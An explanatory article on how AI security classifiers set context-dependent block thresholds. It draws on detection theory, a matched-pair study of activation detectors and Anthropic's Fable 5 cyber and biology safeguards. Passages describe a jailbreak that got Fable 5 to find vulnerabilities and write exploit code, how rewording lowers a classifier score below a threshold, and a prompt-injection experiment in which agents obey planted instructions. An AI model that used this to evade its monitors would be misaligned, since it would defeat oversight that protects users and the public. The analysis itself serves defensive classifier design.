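# Context-dependent thresholds in security classifiers: design, false claims and validation

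## What a security classifier decides and what counts as context

A security classifier scores a request, a model's output or a proposed action for likely harm, and triggers a block or another response when the score passes a threshold. AI companies put these classifiers around models that can find software vulnerabilities, write exploits and reverse-engineer malware, because both attackers and defenders want that help. The simplest design applies one threshold to everyone. A context-dependent threshold varies with facts outside the content being scored: who is asking, what authorization they have, and what system the model is running in.

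Suppose someone uploads a malware sample and asks a model to unpack it, explain how it avoids antivirus software and list the servers it contacts. An incident responder, whose job is to contain a break-in, needs the answer to find the other infected machines. A criminal who bought the same malware could use the same answer to find and change the parts that defenders will recognize. Only the responder should get help, but the two requests can be identical.

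Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, expresses the correct label for a request as H = h(T, I, C), where H is harmful or harmless, T is the text of the request, I is the intent behind it, and C is the context of use, which includes role, target and authorization. The relation is conceptual, and Schwarz does not try to estimate it. Under this relation, a classifier that receives only the text lacks the intent and context that the label also depends on.

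*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) proves a limit on how accurate a classifier can be without the context that decides a case. If two situations present the same visible text but only one is authorized, any fixed rule that reads only the text gives the same answer in both, so it gets one wrong. Randomizing does not help, because a classifier that allows the request with probability p is right with probability p when the request is authorized and 1 − p when it is not, which averages to one half whatever p is. Xiao also built 64 pairs of identical transcripts with opposite permissions. A text-only rule got 64 of 128 decisions right, and a rule that consulted the permission got all 128, as the construction guarantees. The proof covers only the case where the deciding fact is missing from the input. Real criminals often reveal themselves in their wording, so the one-half result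 applies to perfectly matched pairs and is not an estimate of how classifiers perform in practice.

Companies have to pick a rule anyway. In a 2026 post on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists malware reverse engineering as a benign use that it does not intend its classifiers to block, and malware development, including debugging, as a prohibited use that it intends them to block for everybody. The classifiers should therefore allow the criminal in the example to get his analysis but block his request for the modified version. Anthropic says that whether other work, such as penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission) and exploit development, is legitimate or harmful depends on who does it and under what authorization. It lacked good enough controls to tell those people apart, so it expected to block that work on Fable 5 for all users. OpenAI,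 by contrast, includes malware analysis among the tasks on which vetted defenders get fewer classifier-based refusals, which implies that everyone else gets more.

### From input to response

The input is all the content the classifier receives, which can be much more than the user's message. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and material from connected services, so text the user never typed can cause a block. This is awkward for the incident responder, because the malware sample is part of the input.

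The classifier computes a score s(x) for each input x, a single number that rises with the evidence of harm. It blocks the input when s(x) > τ, where τ is the threshold. A higher threshold is more permissive because fewer scores exceed it. The score need not be a probability, and its scale may be meaningful only for that classifier. Schwarz fitted the same kind of detector to the internal activations of five open models, and the thresholds ranged from 8.871 for Llama 3.1 8B to 66.383 for Mistral 7B.

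Designers can choose τ by fixing either the share of harmful requests the classifier catches or the share of ordinary conversations it refuses. Schwarz set the threshold at the fifth percentile of the scores of 100 harmful requests, so as to catch about 95% of such requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set it so that the system would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot use. Their classifiers guard Anthropic's models against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Either method fixes the rate of one kind of error on one sample and accepts whatever rate of the other kind results. Anthropic's post on Fable 5 describes the same choice as a "safety margin", a band of mostly harmless requests that the company blocks for extra assurance. The company made the band wider for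 Fable 5 than for earlier models, knowing that more harmless requests would fall into it.

Systems respond differently to requests that score above the threshold. A system can return an error or pass the request to a weaker model. Anthropic's apps switch to a weaker model by default when a request trips Fable 5's cyber classifier. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the app pauses instead and lets them edit the message. OpenAI holds some requests for additional safety checks and offers a retry on a faster, less capable model. It also monitors accumulated activity as well as single requests. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that past certain thresholds the company may suspend a user's access, or a whole organization's if the organization has not given its users separate identifiers.

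For agents (models that act through software tools), another option is to ask a question. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a design for deciding which tool calls an agent may make. Its six possible outcomes include a clarifying question and a request for confirmation.

The response to a flag matters to the threshold because it determines how much harm a mistake does. Cunningham and colleagues run a classifier that needs little compute over all traffic and send whatever it flags to a more accurate one. In one version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The first threshold can be very low because the system works fine when it checks a tenth of its traffic again, whereas refusing that much would make it useless. A mistaken flag does more harm if the system responds by asking the user to confirm. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026),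 a paper on authorization for groups of agents, argues that a system which constantly stops for confirmation trains people to approve without reading.

### Two error rates and a base rate

Two rates measure the errors a classifier makes at a given threshold. The false block rate, or false positive rate, is the share of legitimate requests that the classifier blocks. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful requests that it lets through.

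Xiao's experiment provides real counts for both. It used DonkeyRail, a public classifier that compares an email agent's reply with the records the agent retrieved. DonkeyRail raises an alert when the overlap is high, on the theory that a copied passage may be a planted instruction on its way to the next agent. The experiment included 19 replies carrying a planted instruction that two later agents then obeyed, and 192 legitimate replies. The table counts every alert as a block.

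| Threshold | Harmful: caught | Harmful: missed | Legitimate: blocked | Legitimate: passed | Miss rate | False block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (default) | 11 | 8 | 70 | 122 | 42% | 36% |
| Higher (calibrated) | 1 | 18 | 15 | 177 | 95% | 8% |

Raising the threshold prevents false alerts on 55 legitimate replies but lets ten more harmful ones through. When the scores of the two groups overlap, no setting of τ eliminates both kinds of error; the choice only affects the balance between them. Nineteen harmful cases is a small sample, and the attacks were all variants of one procedure, so the percentages should not be generalized far beyond this experiment. The pattern of false alerts is more informative. Ordinary acknowledgements of a meeting triggered none, whereas all 30 replies that correctly quoted a record or reused a template triggered one at the default threshold. The user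 had asked for this copying, but the score did not take the request into account.

The chance that a blocked request is harmful depends on both rates and on the base rate, the share of requests in a given context that are harmful. Suppose 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful. At the rates in the table's default row, the classifier catches about 58 of the 100 harmful requests and blocks about 3,610 of the 9,900 legitimate ones, so fewer than 2% of the requests it blocks are harmful. If half of the requests are harmful, that figure rises to 61% with the same classifier and threshold. The base rate plausibly differs widely between a security firm's vetted staff and anonymous accounts, which is the basic reason for letting the threshold differ between them.

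A low overall flag rate can hide a high rate of false blocks for a small group of users. Cunningham and colleagues report that the final version of their system flags 0.05% of production traffic, a share of all requests, harmful and legitimate together. That rate is very good for the average user. But if professional chemists send one request in a thousand, the classifier could block half of their requests, and those blocks alone would account for the entire 0.05%. Classifiers can also wrongly flag basic questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in June 2026 the question "What is protein?" was enough to move a conversation from Fable 5 to a weaker model, though this no longer occurred by the time the article appeared.

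### Declared, verified and deployment context

Context, in the sense that matters for a threshold, comes in kinds that differ mainly in who vouches for it.

Declared authorization is a claim that nobody has checked. The responder types that she works on an incident response team and that the owner of the infected machines has approved the analysis. If the criminal pastes in the same two sentences, the texts match again and Xiao's proof applies to the longer text as it did to the shorter one. A declaration can still carry some information if criminals make it less often than responders do, but nothing in the conversation stops criminals from making it more often once they learn that it works.

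Verified authorization comes from a check outside the conversation, and the result attaches to an account, a project or a request. In Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, for instance, an applicant passes an identity or business check, and the Defense Access tier then covers incident response and malware analysis. The criminal cannot copy this by typing. However, such a check supplies only part of C in Schwarz's formula and nothing of I. A vetted analyst may have bad intentions, and vetting an account provides little evidence about whether the machine under test belongs to a consenting owner. OpenAI notes in its cybersecurity documentation that approved access to a model does not set the scope of an engagement.

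Deployment context covers what the model can access in the system where the classifier runs and how much damage a wrong action there would do. *Safety Sentry* (2026) describes a small model that routes each action an agent proposes to one of three outcomes (execute, ask the user, refuse), with an adjustable threshold between executing and asking. The experiments varied that threshold separately on a high-risk identity service, a medium-risk data service and a low-risk ticketing service. The same trained model served all three, and only the threshold had to change. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* proposes judging this sort of risk by whether the action can be undone. The operator usually knows the deployment context already, so nobody has to ask the user, for example, whether the agent is connected to a password store.

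### Classifier blocks and model refusals

A user's request can fail because of either the language model's training or a classifier. Developers train language models to decline certain requests, and the model writes the refusal itself. The classifier is a separate component with its own score. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes both mechanisms for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, while classifier-based monitors looked for suspicious activity and routed high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2.

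Classifier blocks and model refusals are easy to confuse from outside. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, tell developers that the two are distinct but return the same stop reason, "refusal". A further field can name the classifier responsible, but it is sometimes empty. Anthropic also warns approved members of its verification programme that they may still meet both blocks and refusals on permitted work.

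An operator can raise a classifier's threshold for one account without changing the model, which may still refuse. A sentence such as "I am authorized to do this" may affect the model's trained judgement without changing the classifier's score, or the reverse. Several experiments on claimed authorization use no separate classifier and count only the model's own refusals. Their results show how models respond to such claims and don't measure a classifier's false block rate or miss rate.

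### The precedent in access control

Access control, the branch of computer security that governs who may do what to which resource, has long taken context into account. In attribute-based access control, which Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) define for US federal agencies, a system compares attributes of the user, the resource, the requested operation and sometimes the surroundings with a written policy. Risk-adaptive access control, as defined in *Risk Adaptive (Adaptable) Access Control*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, bases the decision on identity, mission need and the level of security risk, which the system may judge from the strength of the login method or the user's physical location. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* no longer treats a place on the company network as the main sign of trustworthiness. SecurityWeek, summarizing NIST, also describes systems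 that weigh several factors and grant access once the total score reaches a threshold.

Access control and security classifiers use different inputs. Access control can rely on facts such as membership of an incident response team, which an employer can certify and later revoke. Login records can be wrong, and thieves do steal credentials, but there is at least a record to correct. A classifier's score is an estimate based largely on content that the requester writes, and a requester who fails can reword it and try again.

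Designers of authorization systems for agents have responded by limiting what a score may do. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, the classifier is "explicitly not a trusted principal". Its output can only narrow what the agent may do, and low confidence pushes the decision away from immediate execution. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) has evidence support claims about a system and policy turn those claims into authority, which never exceeds a ceiling declared by the responsible person. Under either design, the incident responder could get a higher threshold if somebody checked who she is, but a low score on her request could not raise it.

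That rule protects less where the ceiling is already high. An unknown user with general access to a capable model can use any of its abilities that the classifier fails to block, so each miss has the same effect as granting permission.

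## Why one threshold fails on dual-use requests

A single threshold can fail on a dual-use request in two ways. The score may miss a difference that is in the text, such as whether the user wants malware explained or improved. Or the text may leave out the deciding fact, in which case, as Xiao proved, no rule based only on the text can get every case right.

Schwarz's Entanglement Wall study is mainly about wording. Its harmful and legitimate requests ask for different things, so a careful person could sort most of them by reading them. The study varies the text T in the formula H = h(T, I, C), but it does not observe the user's real intent I or any authorization that the text does not mention. The errors it found are therefore in addition to those that Xiao's proof shows are unavoidable.

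### Matched pairs on one topic

Schwarz tested detectors that read a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a text. Schwarz trained each detector on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and 100 everyday instructions from Alpaca. For a request x, the vector z(x) contains the largest value of each activation component at one layer, taken across the request's tokens (words or fragments of words). The direction v is the average vector for the harmful requests minus the average for the harmless ones, scaled to length one. The score is the dot product s(x) = v · z(x), which is higher when z(x) lies further in the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one.

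Schwarz used another 100 requests from each collection to pick the layer and set the fifth-percentile threshold, then applied each detector and its threshold unchanged to new requests.

The five models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen 2.5 32B. For Llama and the smaller Qwen, Schwarz used community versions whose makers had changed how the models refuse requests.

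The new requests came in pairs. Language models drafted the candidates, and Schwarz reviewed every one by hand. Both requests in a pair had to cover the same concrete topic in a similar form, but one asked for something that would materially help to cause harm, and the other for legitimate work such as analysis, content moderation or authorized defence. The four sets contain 450 pairs, and the main results come from a set of 70.

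Schwarz used the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the scores rank requests. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn harmful request scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one, with ties counting half, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. A perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. In the table, the broad data are 320 further AdvBench requests and 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a benchmark for detecting overcautious models.

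| Model | AUROC, broad data | AUROC, 70 pairs | Harmful caught (of 70) | Legitimate blocked (of 70) | Balanced error after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 | 69 | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 | 69 | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 | 57 | 23% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 | 68 | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 | 48 | 23% |

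The thresholds caught 94–100% of the harmful requests in the pairs, but they also blocked 69–99% of the legitimate ones. The Llama detector let only one legitimate request through. On the other three sets of pairs, the detectors blocked 47–100% of the legitimate requests. The same thresholds blocked at most 3 of the 250 XSTest prompts, so a developer relying on that benchmark would have expected a false block rate of about 1% or less.

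One of Schwarz's controls partly explains why a detector that looks nearly perfect on broad data does so badly on the pairs. Two classifiers that used only the frequencies of words or of short character sequences, and no activations, scored 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad data but 0.535 and 0.567 on the pairs, barely better than chance. Telling AdvBench apart from harmless prompts evidently takes little more than vocabulary, and two requests on the same topic share much of their vocabulary.

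### Why a new threshold leaves most of the problem

The obvious fix is to choose the threshold using matched pairs instead of broad data. Schwarz split the 70 pairs into five groups, found the threshold with the lowest balanced error on four of them, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been the test group. Balanced error is the average of the miss rate and the false block rate. A classifier that blocks everything or nothing has a balanced error of 50%.

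By the counts in the table, the original thresholds had balanced errors of 37–50% on the pairs. Refitting reduced this to 23–33%, or 32 to 46 wrong decisions out of 140. This is an improvement, but a security classifier that gets a quarter of such cases wrong is still too unreliable to use.

The detectors usually rank the two requests in a pair correctly. Depending on the model, the harmful request outscored its partner in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs. The remaining errors can occur because the threshold is the same for every request, while a request's score can depend on its topic as well as on the action requested.

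Suppose a harmful request about ransomware scores 12 and a legitimate one scores 10, while a harmful request about password theft scores 9 and a legitimate one scores 7. Within each topic, the harmful request scores higher. However, any single threshold low enough to catch the harmful request at 9 also blocks the legitimate one at 10. The best single threshold therefore gets one of the four wrong, for a balanced error of 25%. Separate thresholds of 11 for ransomware and 8 for password theft would get all four right.

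The real scores overlap in this way. For Llama, 14 of the 70 legitimate requests scored above the median harmful request, and 17 harmful requests scored below the median legitimate one. For Qwen 2.5 32B, the counts were only 2 and 4, which fits its lower error.

Schwarz uses the term "Entanglement Wall" only for detectors that meet conditions fixed in advance. The detector must rank broad data very well, lose more than 0.10 of AUROC on the pairs, still order pairs better than chance, keep a balanced error above 20% after refitting, and have a confirmed problem at its original threshold. The 95% confidence intervals must also meet these limits. Llama and the two Mistral models met every condition. The two Qwen models gave mixed results, partly because the intervals for their refitted error extended down to 17%. The sample of seventy pairs is small, and only the weaker claim, that ranking gets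 substantially worse on matched requests, holds for all five models.

### How much better training recovers

The distinction between the two members of a matched pair can be learned from the text, although classifiers trained on broad data had not learned it. When Schwarz trained classifiers on the matched pairs themselves, using the activations of three of the models, balanced error on held-out pairs dropped to 4–11%. These classifiers also ranked two other sets of pairs well, with AUROCs of 0.93–0.98.

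That recovery may be overstated. A classifier using only word frequencies, retrained on the same pairs, reached an AUROC of 0.955 and a balanced error of 12%, so the language model that drafted the pairs may have left telltale words that real requests would lack. No second person checked the labels. An automated judge agreed with 94% of them, but it found that the paired requests shared a form in only 72% of its checks.

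The study's pairs are all synthetic, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such requests occur in real traffic. They are single messages in English, the models are small by current standards, and nobody was adapting their wording to get past the detector. Schwarz also never supplied a detector with verified authorization, so the study does not measure how much that information would help.

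### The safety margin on Fable 5

Anthropic faced the same difficulty in setting a boundary for Fable 5, a commercial model whose cyber safeguards also start from activations. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* describes a screen that reads the model's activations, followed by a classifier that makes the final decision on whatever the screen flags. Anthropic trained the classifiers on cyber exchanges that broke its rules and on attacks generated by automated red-teamers (programs that look for ways past a safeguard). Schwarz's error rates therefore do not apply to Fable 5, although the problem of overlapping scores may.

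In July 2026 Anthropic published the four categories of cyber use that it trains these classifiers to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, evading antivirus software, moving stolen data out, sabotaging power or water systems | Block for everyone |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, privilege escalation, exploit development, finding vulnerabilities that other available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
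| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, patching, log analysis, incident response | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the techniques in the prohibited category, including defence evasion and data exfiltration, but prohibits them because they help attackers far more than they help defenders. The policy therefore denies help with these techniques to red teams (hired attackers who test an organization's defences), however accurately the classifier assesses their requests.

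The safety margin mostly affects requests in the two lower rows. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, which means the company has lowered the score threshold to miss fewer harmful requests.

A margin also helps against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail. If an attacker rewords a harmful request and lowers its score from 10 to 7, the request gets past a threshold of 8 but not a threshold of 5. Anthropic expects many jailbreaks to be narrow, unlocking some of the behaviour in the margin but not the behaviour it most wants to prevent.

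Anthropic put the first publicized bypass of Fable 5 in this class. Researchers at Amazon had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the US government responded to their report by placing export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. The order required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. This is an extreme case of what happens when a rule depends on a fact about the user that the provider can't check.

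According to Anthropic, less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. It concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work inside the margin. Anthropic was judging its own product in a dispute with a regulator, though it named the models it used for the comparison. By the time the controls ended on 30 June, it had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how many more.

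### Who pays for the margin

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In those sessions, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over.

Security professionals saw far more than their share of these interventions, if early accounts are typical. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told CSO that Fable 5 passed his routine incident response, detection and basic forensic work to Opus 4.8. Anthropic itself lists incident response as a benign use. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models and reports that the company's customers wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Two anecdotes cannot establish a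 false block rate for defenders, but they suggest that the margin loses Anthropic business as well as goodwill.

Under one rule in the July policy, Fable 5 was supposed to help find vulnerabilities that other models could find and withhold those they could not. This would have been hard for any classifier to follow. A user who uploads a program and asks for its flaws does not know what they are, so the request looks the same whether the program contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw only a top expert would notice. The classifier can also check the output, but it would still need to know what every competing model can find.

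Anthropic dropped this distinction for source code in *Made with Fable 5.1*, its September 2026 announcement of the next version. Fable 5.1 may search source code for vulnerabilities, but it still passes requests to scan compiled programs to an Opus model. A classifier can generally distinguish source code from a compiled binary. The difference may also be weak evidence about the user, since the owner of a proprietary program has the source and an outsider usually doesn't, although anyone can download open-source code.

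### Moving the threshold and improving the classifier

A company that announces fewer false blocks may have raised the threshold, improved the classifier or changed its policy on what to block. Readers can't tell which from the false block rate alone. Raising the threshold reduces false blocks but lets more harmful requests through, whereas a better classifier can reduce false blocks without missing more harm.

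In Schwarz's results on Qwen 2.5 32B, the main detector caught 66 of the 70 harmful requests but blocked 48 of the 70 legitimate ones. A logistic regression trained on the same broad data, with its threshold set by the same rule, blocked only 2 legitimate requests but caught only 30 harmful ones. Someone who reported only the false blocks could claim a 96% reduction, even though more than half of the harmful requests got through. The logistic regression ranked the pairs only slightly better than the main detector (AUROC 0.874 against 0.860), so most of the change came from where its threshold happened to fall.

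On Mistral 7B, Schwarz also fitted a detector to a larger and more varied reference collection of 3,008 requests in 43 categories, using a method that accounts for how activations vary within each class. False blocks fell from 69 to 14, while the number of harmful requests caught went from 69 to 68. These results may somewhat overstate the detector's accuracy, because Schwarz chose the method after seeing that it ranked these pairs well. On the other three sets, it caught 85–88% of harmful requests and blocked 7–14% of legitimate ones, which is still much better than the original detector, which blocked nearly everything.

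Anthropic's biology safeguards are harder to classify. The company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, even though it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) explains how the company narrowed the block. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution (the written rules that separate permitted from restricted content) and described benign uses in detail. They consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own testing, switches to a weaker model on biology queries fell by about 85%. Users could get help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, while queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

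This changed more than the threshold, since a rewritten rule and new examples can teach a classifier to distinguish a question about a blood test from one about altering a virus. However, the 85% figure does not measure how much the classifier improved, because any sensible exception to a block on nearly everything removes many blocks. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no miss rate from before or after the change. The September announcement then applied the same 85% figure to benign questions about medicine and elementary biology, a narrower category than all biology fallbacks.

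The cyber figures for Fable 5.1 also reflect more than one cause. Anthropic reports 60% fewer false positives than before and about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. It attributes part of the drop to the new permission to look for vulnerabilities. That part comes from a change of policy and could have occurred without any improvement in the classifier's accuracy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) adds that the company kept a wide margin because Fable 5.1 has stronger cyber capabilities, and that its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of the less capable Opus 5. The right threshold evidently depends on what the model could do for an attacker, even if the request is the same.

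The system card also defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". Anthropic intends to block penetration testing on Fable 5.1, so it does not count a blocked penetration test as a false positive, even when the tester has a signed contract and the request is legitimate. Anthropic could therefore reduce its false positives to zero and still block this tester.

### Errors that need facts from outside the text

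Better classifiers can remove errors on requests that make the user's purpose clear, such as a parent's question about a blood test, a programmer's request to fix a bug, or an analyst's request to explain malware but not modify it. Schwarz's matched training and Anthropic's biology update both suggest that classifiers can improve a lot on such requests, and a company should try to improve them before it asks users to prove who they are. But the gains depend on users being reasonably honest, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

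After a summer of retraining, Fable 5.1 still passed requests involving penetration testing, exploit development, and life sciences research and development to Opus models. Biology poses a similar difficulty to security because scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and a weapons programme may want to grow the same pathogen.

Suppose 100 people send an identical request for a working exploit against a particular program, and five of them are criminals. All 100 requests get the same score. If the threshold is above that score, the classifier misses five harmful requests, and if it is below, the classifier blocks 95 legitimate ones. Retraining can change the score, but only for all 100 requests at once. To separate the two groups, the system needs a fact that differs between them, such as an employer, a contract or ownership of the target. Users can assert such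 a fact in the prompt, where the model may refuse them anyway, or the provider can verify it before granting access. Schwarz recommends using such authenticated evidence directly in the decision and not letting a high score alone override it.

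## How context should move the threshold

A provider that has verified a user's employer could switch the classifier off for that user, raise the threshold a little, or change nothing. The right choice depends on how often similar users send harmful requests, how serious each kind of error is, and how well the score separates harmful requests from legitimate ones. Detection theory combines these quantities in one formula.

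### Deriving the rule

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful given its score, M the cost of a miss, and B the cost of a false block. Allowing the request has an expected cost of p × M, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

p × M > (1 − p) × B, or equivalently p / (1 − p) > B / M.

The quantity p / (1 − p) is the odds of harm. By Bayes' rule, it equals the odds before anyone looks at the score, π / (1 − π), multiplied by the likelihood ratio L(s). Here π is the base rate, and L(s) is how many times more often harmful requests get the score s than legitimate requests do. Substituting this product and rearranging gives the rule:

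**Block when L(s) > (B / M) × (1 − π) / π.**

If L(s) rises with s, the threshold τ is the score at which the two sides are equal. Iowa State University's *EE 527, Detection and Estimation Theory* gives the test in both forms, one for the odds of harm and one for the likelihood ratio, and only the likelihood ratio form contains the base rate.

Suppose a miss is as bad as 100 false blocks and 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. The right-hand side is then (1/100) × 999 = 9.99, so the system should block a request only if its score is about ten times as common among harmful requests as among legitimate ones. The relative harm of the two errors can easily outweigh the base rate. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, consider a population with five negative cases for every positive one. If both errors are equally bad, the required ratio is 5. If a miss is 25 times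 as bad as a false alarm, the ratio falls to 1/5, and the system should act even on some cases that look more negative than positive.

B and M are each the difference between two outcomes, and it is easy to miscalculate them by using inconsistent baselines. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) identifies this mistake in the cost table of a standard dataset on bank loans. For a security classifier, M is the harm from answering a harmful request minus the harm that would still happen if the request were blocked. If the attacker can get the same answer from another model, M may be small even when the attack is very harmful.

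### When the score is already a probability

Some classifiers output an estimate of p. For these, the rule p / (1 − p) > B / M simplifies to blocking when p > B / (B + M). If a miss is as bad as 100 false blocks, the cut-off is 1/101, or about 1%. The base rate isn't in this formula because p already includes it. If the classifier also used the user's credential to estimate p, then p includes the credential too, and one cut-off works for all users with the same B and M.

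A verified user and a stranger who send the same text have different probabilities of harm. The operator can include that difference in the probability and keep a fixed threshold, or leave it out of the score and use a different threshold for each user. The two policies are equivalent, so a fixed threshold on the probability is consistent with letting context move the threshold on the score.

An operator can easily count a credential twice by telling the classifier about the user's access tier and also raising the threshold for that tier.

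The simple rule also requires a calibrated classifier, meaning that about 20% of the requests it rates as 20% likely to be harmful are in fact harmful. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues explain in *Classifier Calibration* (2021) that many machine learning methods produce overconfident probabilities, which developers can correct using data held back from training. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that without this correction, a cut-off calculated from costs does not guarantee the expected error rates. The problem is severe for a cut-off near 1%, because an operator would need many harmful examples to learn whether requests rated at 1% are harmful 1% or 3% of the time.

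A calibrated probability also depends on the base rate in the data used to estimate it. Elkan proved that it can be converted to a new base rate by multiplying the old odds of harm by the new prior odds and dividing by the old prior odds. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and legitimate requests gives a request a 90% chance of being harmful, which is odds of 9 to 1. Where only 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, the odds become 9/999 and the probability is about 0.9%. At the costs above, the system should narrowly allow the request despite its original score of 90%.

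### What a claim is worth

A credential or a typed claim is a piece of evidence with its own likelihood ratio. Let a be the share of harmful requests that come with the claim and b the share of legitimate requests that do. Then

**odds of harm after the claim = odds before the claim × a / b.**

In an invented example, 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, everyone sends the same number of requests, and 30% of legitimate users hold a certain credential. If 1% of attackers hold it too, the holders send 299,700 legitimate requests and 10 harmful ones. The base rate among holders is then about 1 in 30,000, thirty times lower than the 1 in 1,000 across all requests.

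If 60% of attackers hold the credential, holders send 600 harmful requests and the base rate among holders is about 1 in 500, which makes the credential a mildly bad sign. A typed statement that anyone can make can be a worse sign. If 90% of attackers type it and only 30% of legitimate users do, the base rate among those who type it is about 1 in 330.

Keeping the credential from attackers can make it more informative than giving it to more legitimate users. Giving it to every legitimate user would raise the share who hold it, b, from 30% to 100%, making it about three times as informative. Reducing the share of attackers who hold it from 10% to 1% would make it ten times as informative. A provider can therefore accept a programme that many legitimate users never join, as long as very few attackers get in.

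Attackers choose their own value of a for a declared claim, and they will raise it as soon as the claim helps them. The same applies more weakly to verified credentials, since a permissive tier gives attackers a reason to steal or buy credentials.

### A worked example

To turn these odds into thresholds, suppose that legitimate requests have scores with a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and that harmful requests have scores distributed as N(4,1). These distributions are invented too, and they separate the two groups more cleanly than most of Schwarz's detectors separated matched pairs. The ratio of the two densities is

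L(s) = exp(−(s − 4)² / 2) / exp(−s² / 2) = exp(4s − 8).

Setting this equal to R, the right-hand side of the rule, gives τ = 2 + ln(R) / 4. For an unknown user, R = 9.99 and τ is about 2.58. For a credential holder, R is about 300 and τ is about 3.43 if 1% of attackers also hold the credential. In every row of the table, one miss is weighted the same as 100 false blocks.

| Who sends the request | Base rate | Threshold | False block rate | Miss rate |
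|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with no context | 1 in 1,000 | 2.58 | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| Holders, if 1% of attackers hold the credential | 1 in 30,000 | 3.43 | 0.03% | 28.3% |
| Non-holders, in the same case | 1 in 710 | 2.49 | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| Holders, if 60% of attackers hold the credential | 1 in 500 | 2.40 | 0.8% | 5.5% |
| People making a free claim that 90% of attackers make | 1 in 330 | 2.30 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

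Across the million requests, replacing the single threshold with separate ones for holders and non-holders reduces false blocks from about 5,000 to about 4,570 and misses from about 77 to about 68. With this score, no change to a single threshold could reduce both. If each miss counts as much as 100 false blocks, the weighted total of errors falls by 11%.

That saving is modest because most attackers are outside the verified group, where little changes. Verified users benefit much more, with false blocks among them falling from about 1,500 to 92. Legitimate users without the credential, such as hobbyists and independent researchers who cannot get verified, do slightly worse than before because lacking it is now weak evidence against them.

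In the example, double counting the credential by applying its factor of 30 twice would raise the threshold for holders to 4.28. That is above the average harmful score, and the classifier would miss 61% of holders' harmful requests.

### Why the miss rates differ

The miss rate is 28% for verified users and 6.5% for everyone else, but only 10 of the 299,710 requests from verified users are harmful, so the higher rate means about three misses instead of one. Keeping the public threshold for this group would block about 1,500 legitimate requests to stop nine harmful ones. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about network intrusion detection, where false alarms limit how useful a detector can be when attacks are rare.

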